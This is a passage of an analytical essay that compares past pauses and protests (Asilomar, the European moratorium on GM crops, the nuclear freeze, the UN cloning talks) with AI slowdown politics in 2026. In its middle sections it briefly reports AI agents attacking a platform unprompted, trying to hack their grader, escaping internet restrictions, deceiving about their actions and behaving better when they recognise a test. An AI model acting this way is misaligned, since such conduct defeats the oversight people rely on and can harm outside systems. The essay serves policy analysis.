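During the AI debate of 2026, Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, cited Asilomar as a model of voluntary restraint by scientists. Historians writing in Issues in Science and Technology call the biologists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process, based mainly on evidence from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT.

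On the evening that the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci convened a special hearing on the research. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city formed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and the research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Scientists explained their proposed experiments to people outside the field, and supporters of rival safety plans debated each other. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Civic groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places worked out their own rules rather than simply adopting the federal ones.

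The historians' account is right about the rules but less accurate about the pause. No city or legislature took part in the decision to stop in 1974, and Congress did not seriously consider bills on the subject until 1977, so fear of legislation is unlikely to have been the main motive. That fear may have mattered more later. Berg and his colleague Maxine Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had avoided restrictive laws by being open about their work and agreeing on how to do it.

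Scientists devised most of the technical safety rules, which Cambridge tightened but did not replace. Local bodies added inspections and the consent of residents, which the biologists could not have supplied themselves. Without the NIH and the cities, the Asilomar recommendations would have depended on voluntary compliance just as biotechnology was becoming profitable. The episode is therefore good evidence that researchers can pause briefly of their own accord, but it gives little reason to think they can keep governing themselves for years.

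In March 1978 an expert report in the *Federal Register* concluded that the danger to the general public was too small to matter in practice, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines soon afterwards. Commercial pressure was also growing, and many molecular biologists had become shareholders, executives or consultants in the new industry. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to evidence and how much to money. Relaxing the rules looks reasonable in hindsight because the feared epidemics never came, although the people who did it could not have been certain that none would.

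### The call to slow down in 2026

The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training did not lead the big companies to stop. In July 2026 several of their leaders signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with the risks, and warned that competition made it hard for one company to do so alone. The statement was much weaker than Berg's letter, which told researchers what to stop doing.

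In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 125 million views. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Leaving then makes his warning hard to dismiss as an attempt to talk up Anthropic's value, though he could still be wrong. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared it would cut corners as the pressure increased.

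*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Other researchers had already left both companies over safety. Like Rotblat's departure, these resignations probably did little to slow the work directly. But unlike Rotblat, who had to keep quiet, Coxon could tell the public why he was leaving.

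Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. According to a University of Cambridge paper cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Anthropic's own systems were completing 26 per cent of its in-house AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

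His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

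Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that training and technical progress need not halt, so he was not asking for a pause in Berg's sense.

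He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent. Studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument has some force, but if a pause is only useful once models are powerful enough to be dangerous, companies will have to stop just when their models are worth the most.

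Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry had to slow down and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call too. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is closer to Szilard's plan than to Berg's, and it would do little about models that break out during testing, as models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had already done.

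According to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Trump did not accept the call. Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto likens the executives to Oppenheimer facing Truman. Those at Anthropic and OpenAI are in a stronger position than Oppenheimer was, because their companies own their models and could stop training them without asking the president.

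Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the terms of a slowdown, even if he is sincere.

OpenAI briefly did more than Amodei had proposed. In late September, one of its agents found a gap in its internet restrictions during a training task and queried a public chatbot. The company paused training of its most advanced models and, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor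 on tests of whether it followed people's intentions and had been more deceptive about its own actions. The halt in training was a voluntary pause, but it covered only one company, and OpenAI would decide when to end it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

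The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control, none of which requires anyone to stop or slow down. It will monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into outside systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor will assess it from outside, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards, and, according to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

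Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties, responsible agency or named auditors. The NIH guidelines were not law either, but the NIH could enforce them because it controlled the grants. The accord may be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises could allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that break them. That might work against a company that hired no auditor, but it would be harder to use against one with weak controls, because the text requires only that controls be "robust".

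The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of more independent AI products and was reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

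### What the companies did next

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI had similarly promised to admit evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes both commitments but thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

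Amodei announced further measures on 30 November. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January and might delay it again. The delay had freed staff for security work, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* notes that in the same essay Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

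The 14-day wait resembles Berg's pause more closely than anything else the companies did that autumn, because it stops a particular kind of work for a definite time. But it is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models lie between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days to that period, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days, because the company could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait.

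Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants mandatory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, believes companies can build it safely, and does not want to forgo its benefits. Only the first of these objections would disappear if China stopped too. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would then support a pause, which would show how much of his position depends on China.

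The accord's voluntary measures had not stopped the industry's work. In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described companies still developing more advanced models, with AI doing more of the work by itself.

### Whether the conditions of 1974 hold for AI

The biologists' pause had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments, public money paid for much of the work, there was little commercial pressure, and everyone expected the pause to be short.

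AI comes closest to meeting the first of these conditions, because only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models. Suppose that each of the six companies whose executives signed the accord had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others. The chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With twenty companies it would be about 12 per cent. In reality the companies would watch one another, so one defection would make others more likely, while reliable outside evaluators could reassure each company that its rivals had stopped. The leading Chinese companies would also have to take part, and none of them signed the accord.

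Competition law is another obstacle. Biologists could agree in a public letter to stop an experiment, but rival companies may break the law if they agree to limit what they develop. Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

No single public funder has as much power over AI companies as the NIH had over biologists. The companies depend on private investors, who have mostly funded faster development. Oh considers this the important difference from Asilomar, because genetic engineering had little commercial value in 1975 and enormous sums now depend on AI. Shares in chipmakers fell after Amodei's first essay, as investors worried that companies would delay building data centres. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he announced the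 delay to its next model. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, but investors evidently do not punish every delay, though they might respond differently to one that lasted a year.

The biologists also knew roughly when their pause would end and what they had to do before then. They had about seven months to estimate the hazards and agree on precautions at a planned conference. Amodei has suggested something similar for AI, a series of checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model was safe before developing or releasing it further. But safety tests are harder to trust for AI than for bacteria, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Coxon says that advanced models now routinely do recognise this. A company could therefore reach the end of its pause with good test results and still not know whether it was safe to resume.

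## How public opposition stopped genetically modified crops in Europe

Unlike the biologists who chose to stop in 1974, the companies selling genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe in the late 1990s wanted to carry on. Within about three years, however, supermarkets had removed GM products from their shelves and governments had stopped approving new ones. This was effective opposition, meaning public pressure that changes what companies may build or sell. It succeeded without enormous crowds. Small groups, including protesters who dressed as superheroes and occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto, won much of the press coverage.

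### From indifference to a halt

In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was. The German Greens and a few other groups were already questioning its safety, but Europe had almost no rules on GM organisms until 1990. According to *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), the debate reached the wider public only in late 1996, when the first GM shipments arrived from the United States and governments were arguing over an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis.

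The timing was bad for companies selling GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM crops. But the French had also been through scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood, and Bonny argues that such affairs convinced people that companies and officials would sometimes disregard a health risk to protect economic interests. Official statements that GM food was safe therefore did little to reassure people.

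Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. In a 2001 survey of about 16,000 people across the European Union (EU), 71 per cent said they did not want GM food. Some 56 per cent thought it dangerous, 17 per cent did not, and the rest did not know. Bonny warns that people answer such questions quickly and out of context, so the rise over time is probably more informative than any single figure.

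Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and organic farming associations began the campaign, and consumer groups, religious groups and a French farmers' union joined later. They blocked ships, leafleted shoppers, sued and lobbied, and some activists destroyed crops. From about 1997, journalists increasingly repeated their arguments. The campaigners also had their own reasons to continue, since the issue rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble.

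Governments and shops then began to restrict or drop GM products. European law allowed a country to restrict a GM product provisionally even after the EU had approved it, and the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre, lists six countries that did: Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains and food manufacturers followed by spring 1999. A GM tomato paste that had gone on sale in 1996 disappeared from shops in 1999, according to Just Food.

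In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would "take steps to have any new authorisations" suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Seven others promised not to approve any GM product until it had been shown to be harmless. Of the 15 member states, only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration. *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), on the Danish site eu.dk, reproduces both declarations.

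### When the halt began and ended

Accounts date the halt differently, partly because they refer to different events. A chronology on the campaign site GMWatch (2004) puts the EU's last approvals of GM foods in April 1998 and its last approval of live GM plants, two kinds of carnation, in October 1998. When the United States, Canada and Argentina later challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Americans and Canadians counted from October. The WTO's panel instead found a moratorium from June 1999, the month of the declarations, to August 2003. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American government's case record, shows that the second date is simply when the WTO established the panel. The National Agricultural Law Center attributes the October date to the panel, apparently by mistake.

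The halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for use as food (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). The EU had gone about six years without approving a new GM food.

The moratorium was de facto, meaning that approvals stopped without a law requiring it, although *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003) calls it "formal". InforMEA, a United Nations-backed portal on environmental treaties, explains that the World Trade Organization panel used the term "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted the measure. The EU told the panel that no moratorium existed. This informality was useful to the governments involved because they had no text to defend in parliament or in court.

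The complainants won at the WTO in 2006. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined, and found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. As ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* points out, the panel did not decide whether the general moratorium had a scientific basis, because it did not class the moratorium as a food-safety measure in its own right. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but then agreed to suspend the proceedings. The ruling did not restore American farmers' European market. In 2018 European farmers planted roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

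### Why the opposition worked

Mad cow disease and Dolly are often described as trigger events, which quickly change public attention or opinion whether or not they bear logically on a technology's risk. They probably did help, since press coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile soon afterwards, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. Britain was at the centre of the mad cow crisis, yet opposition rose less there (18 percentage points) than in Greece (30). In 2001 the British were still among the Europeans least likely to think GM food dangerous. Europeans had also never been enthusiastic about GM food. Boy's *GMOs* found no majority for it at any point in some 15 years of EU surveys. The events of 1996 and 1997 seem to have added to existing unease, which campaigners and journalists then turned into a political issue.

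By 1999 the campaigners also had allies in the Green parties, which were part of the governing coalitions in France and Germany, and among some Christian Democrats elsewhere. Yet Germany signed only the milder of the two declarations, so having Greens in government did not by itself determine a country's position.

What those allies could do depended on the EU's many veto points, the places in a political system where one body can block a decision. To approve a GM crop, the member states needed a qualified majority, with votes weighted roughly by population. Under the weights of the time, the five governments that wanted a suspension held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block. (The GMWatch chronology says they needed Belgium and Austria as well, which is wrong on these numbers.)

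A blocked vote did not by itself ban a product, however, because the Commission could approve it when the member states failed to reach a decision, as it did with the sweetcorn in 2004. The halt could last only if the Commission also refrained from using this power, and InforMEA's summary of the ruling attributes the halt to the five states, the Commission or both. The Commission might have overruled five governments on an obscure technical matter, but this was much harder when most of the public opposed the crops.

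Finally, shoppers had little to lose by rejecting GM food. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and any saving in the price of food was small. *Agricultural biotechnology and public attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) found that Europeans continued to support medical uses of biotechnology while turning against GM food. If they had just disliked tampering with genes, we would expect them to have objected to both. Shoppers had no reason to accept even a tiny risk for the same food, whereas a patient may accept some risk for a new drug.

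The same crops caused much less controversy in the United States. American surveys that Bonny cites showed that most people were willing to buy GM food, though the share fell slightly between 1997 and 2002. The questions mentioned the benefits, which probably made the answers more favorable. American shoppers gained no more from the crops than Europeans did, so the lack of benefit cannot by itself explain the opposition in Europe. But Americans had not recently been through a domestic food scandal on the scale of mad cow disease. Federal agencies also made the main decisions, so a state could not hold up approval for the whole country in the way a few European governments could hold it up for the European Union.

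### Trade protection, precaution and the science

American officials and companies had reason to suspect protectionism, since the halt to GM approvals kept out American maize. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, point out that the EU did not treat imported GM products worse than European ones. A rule that is neutral on paper can still favour local farmers if most of the affected goods come from abroad, but the halt also hurt European industry. Mitchell reports that field trials of GM crops in the EU fell by 87 per cent between 1998 and 2003, which a government trying to protect its own biotechnology companies would hardly have wanted. Protection may have benefited some farmers, but it does not explain the timing of the halt.

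The timing also counts against the explanation that Europeans are more cautious than Americans about new technology in general. The EU had approved 18 GM plant varieties by October 1998. France was among the most supportive governments in June 1996 but helped to lead the call for a suspension three years later, and a national culture does not change that fast. American regulators were also stricter than European ones on a number of hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. European treaties did contain a precautionary principle, which lets governments act before they have proof of harm, and governments invoked it in their June 1999 declarations. But the principle seems to have given them a legal argument for doing what voters already wanted.

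The campaigners' success is poor evidence that GM food was dangerous. Most experts now think that the GM foods on the market are as safe as conventional ones, and the EU's own regulators had already judged the banned products safe. Howse and Horn argue, however, that some of the national bans reflected a serious second look at weak risk assessments, even if public distrust had prompted them. If a movement against AI succeeded, that would not show that its fears were justified either.

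### How long it lasted

Europe began to relax its rules in 2026, and only for some plants. The dispute this time was over gene editing, which makes targeted changes to a plant's DNA. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM law. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to change this, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to EU regulation of GM organisms in three decades.

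The law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants once regulators have verified them, though their seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes remain under the GM rules, including risk assessment, and countries may still forbid farmers to grow them. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide. Those were the main traits of the crops Europeans fought over in the 1990s. According to the European Commission, the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the old ones cover gene-edited plants too.

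### Protest against AI since 2023

In 2023 a researcher studied the campaign against GM crops to see whether protest could bring about a pause in AI development in the United States. He disclosed that he had joined several AI protests. He reviewed the literature and surveyed six historians of the GM controversy. He had spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops but only about ten on social movements in general, so he was less confident about the lessons for AI.

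He saw some reasons for optimism. Polls showed that many Americans were worried about AI, small protests were already making the news, and he thought the AI lobby was probably weaker than the biotechnology lobby had been in the 1990s. The main obstacle was that no party in power, and hardly any politician, supported a pause. He also doubted that consumer boycotts would stop AI companies, because the companies were spending heavily on future models and did not depend on short-term profit.

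In a companion study he estimated that protest had raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. His estimate for Germany's exit from nuclear power was 10 to 30 points. These numbers are informed guesses, because nobody can observe how the 1990s would have gone without Greenpeace. He also chose cases in which opponents of a technology had won at least something, so his comparison cannot show how often protest fails.

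His judgement about allies is now out of date. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring list several other supporters of strict limits, including Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, who wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna is preparing a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

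The lobbying comparison is also out of date. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The two main political groups funded by the AI industry spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterms alone. These are different kinds of spending, and the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but the AI industry is clearly no longer the smaller spender. But more than half of the $117 million came from the group that wants stricter rules, whereas anti-GM campaigners had no such support from the biotechnology industry.

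There have also been possible trigger events. The researcher had suggested that a strike by AI workers might be one, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came fairly close. His post drew attention, but we can't tell from the number of views how many people changed their minds.

Even with allies, AI protesters face a harder task than the anti-GM campaigners did, because an American company needs no federal licence to train a more powerful model. In Europe, a seed company could not sell a new crop without permission, so friendly governments only had to withhold it. Opponents of AI have to get a law passed, and every veto point that helped the European campaigners now works against them. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump opposes strict limits, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the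 commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but work would continue unless the secretary intervened.

### Data centres

Data centres are the closest current parallel to GM crops, because companies usually need permission to build them. The benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, while the neighbours live with many of the drawbacks. The restrictions that American voters passed in November 2026 were not all bans, but even an extra stage of approval can delay a project for months.

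This opposition is effective against particular buildings, but it is much less certain that it limits superintelligence, because a county can refuse a data centre only on its own land. Suppose a company has ten suitable sites and each community has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the company will probably find somewhere to build. If resentment spread nationally, the refusals would no longer be independent and the company's odds would get worse, though it could still look for a site abroad. In the EU, by contrast, five governments could hold up a crop for all 15 countries.

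If local opposition kept the country's total computing capacity a fifth below what it would otherwise have been, and capacity doubled every year, the industry would reach any given level log₂(1/0.8) years later, or about four months. Halving capacity would delay it by a year. These delays could matter if people used the time well, but they are short compared with the six years Europe went without a new GM food. The companies could also protect their most advanced research by giving ordinary customers less computing power, in which case local restrictions would affect chatbots before they affected work on superintelligence.

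Most residents are not trying to stop superintelligence, and Congress could satisfy many of them without addressing superintelligence at all. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. A House bill would make data centres pay for all the energy and infrastructure they need. If such laws worked, electricity customers would have less to complain about and companies might build faster. Similarly, the five European governments had asked for labelling and tracing rules, and the EU resumed approvals once it had them. But many Europeans had objected to the food itself, and they still did not want to eat it once it was labelled.

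Local opposition to data centres may affect superintelligence more through the politicians it helps elect. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan with a campaign centred on opposing local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development. In Europe, the governments that banned GM crops at home could also vote against them in Brussels. American town councils have no vote in Congress, so their opposition can become national AI policy only if voters elect more people like Lawrence.

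## How a debate stalls although most people agree

Europeans who did not want GM food stopped new approvals within about three years. Elsewhere, majorities have wanted limits on a technology for much longer without getting any binding ones. A debate has stalled when it produces no binding decision while the technology keeps developing.

A moratorium stops the work, but a stalled debate may not. Delay alone could keep new GM crops out of Europe because they needed approval, but delaying an AI bill does not stop AI development.

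A debate is split when most members of one identifiable group, such as a party, disagree with most members of another. Splits often cause stalls, but a legislature can also stall when most people in every party want roughly the same thing.

The same gap in the law can also result when someone with authority deliberately decides not to regulate. On the day of the White House accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The administration has also worked to prevent rules. In February it told the leader of Utah's senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state house committee without dissent, but it died in the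 senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

President Trump has a policy on AI regulation and has mostly got his way. He has resisted a standing set of rules, though he does not object to every binding measure. In June his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Congress, members of both parties keep proposing standing rules but cannot get them passed. This stall could end if someone found a bill that enough members could accept, whereas the president's policy will last until he changes his mind or leaves office.

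### A popular freeze and a determined president

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, advised American peace groups to stop asking the United States to halt its nuclear build-up alone. She said the great majority of Americans would agree if the groups asked both superpowers to halt. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which grew out of this idea, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under an agreement that each side could verify.

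Forsberg was right about public opinion. In 1982 freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that they passed in nine of the ten states and in all but three of the other places. Nearly a million people marched in New York that June. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it, almost the same as the year before.

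President Ronald Reagan wanted a large nuclear build-up, and his officials took the freeze campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies whose members were to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

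In spring 1983 the Democratic-controlled House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. Even a victory in both houses would not have produced a freeze, because only the president could negotiate with Moscow. Forsberg had made the proposal popular by including the Soviet Union, but this also made it depend on Reagan's cooperation. Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and the campaign dwindled as the press lost interest after 1983.

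Support for the freeze was broad but weak, and it seldom decided how people voted. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan beat them with about 59 per cent of the vote. If 72 per cent of voters still favoured a freeze, the other 28 per cent could have supplied less than half of Reagan's vote, so most of his voters would have supported a freeze that he opposed. Support in Congress could be just as weak. Later in the month that it passed its freeze resolution, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have prohibited.

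### Whether the campaign changed policy anyway

Wittner argues that the freeze campaign was much more successful than it looked. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, amid protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev did not come to power until March 1985, so his leadership cannot explain either change. David Cortright, a veteran disarmament campaigner writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, makes the same point about timing.

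Reagan's own views are harder to rule out. He had long disliked nuclear weapons. In November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress, he offered to cancel the planned deployment of American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its equivalents. But Europeans had already held huge protests against those missiles, so the offer does not show what he would have done without public pressure. His remark about Andropov suggests that public pressure affected when he acted on his dislike of nuclear weapons, even if it did not create the dislike.

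The campaign explains the later treaties less well. American protest peaked in 1982 and 1983, and in late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. The two countries agreed to eliminate those missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, after the campaign had lost most of its momentum. The most obvious change in between was that Gorbachev had come to power. Wittner argues that the Western peace movement had influenced Gorbachev, who said so himself. However, Gorbachev had an interest in pleasing Western campaigners, and a weak economy gave him good reason to cut military spending whatever they thought.

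Claudia Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, thinks it makes little sense to credit the treaty to either the movement or the diplomats alone. She argues that the campaign strengthened an anti-nuclear consensus, which made the treaty easier to imagine and negotiate. Her argument is plausible, but it would be hard to find evidence against it, since almost any treaty signed after a large protest movement would fit.

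The evidence of influence is firmer where Congress controlled the money. Cortright credits a campaign against the MX with helping to reduce the planned force from 200 missiles to 50, and another campaign with persuading Congress to cut off funds for nuclear tests in 1992. President George H. W. Bush disliked the end of testing but signed the spending bill that contained it. In the early 1990s the United States was still deploying new Trident missiles on its submarines, and the superpowers had reduced their arsenals without ever agreeing to the freeze, so Wittner goes too far when he writes that the freeze campaign had secured its objectives by then.

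### The cloning treaty

The freeze had a powerful opponent, but the United Nations negotiations over human cloning produced no treaty even though hardly any government opposed their main aim.

To clone an animal, scientists usually put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. If the egg develops into an embryo, they can place it in a womb, as researchers did to produce Dolly the sheep. Doing this to produce a baby is called reproductive cloning. Research cloning begins the same way, but scientists destroy the embryo to obtain stem cells, which they use to study diseases or look for treatments.

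In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to pass this ban quickly, while almost everyone agreed on it, and deal with research cloning later. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries would accept only a ban on both kinds of cloning.

These countries had a serious reason to refuse the narrower treaty. If an embryo has the moral status of a person, then a law that lets scientists create cloned embryos but forbids them to implant any would in effect require the embryos' destruction. They also argued that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, it would be hard to stop someone from implanting one. Britain, Belgium and others replied that research cloning might lead to treatments for serious diseases. They would not join a treaty that banned such research, so a total ban would not have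 bound several of the countries best able to clone a human being.

Neither side could get what it wanted. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in 2004 the same two proposals were still competing. Italy then suggested a non-binding declaration. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted one by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government could read this as condemning all research cloning or only the kinds it already considered wrong.

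Britain voted against the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning and continued to allow research cloning, which scientists in Newcastle had been licensed to do since August 2004. The failure to agree on a treaty banning reproductive cloning may have done little harm, since Britain and many other countries had banned it in their own laws and nobody is known to have cloned a baby. But cloning a person was difficult and brought little profit, so there was much less pressure to break national laws than there would be to break limits on advanced AI.

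### How three-quarters of a parliament can lose

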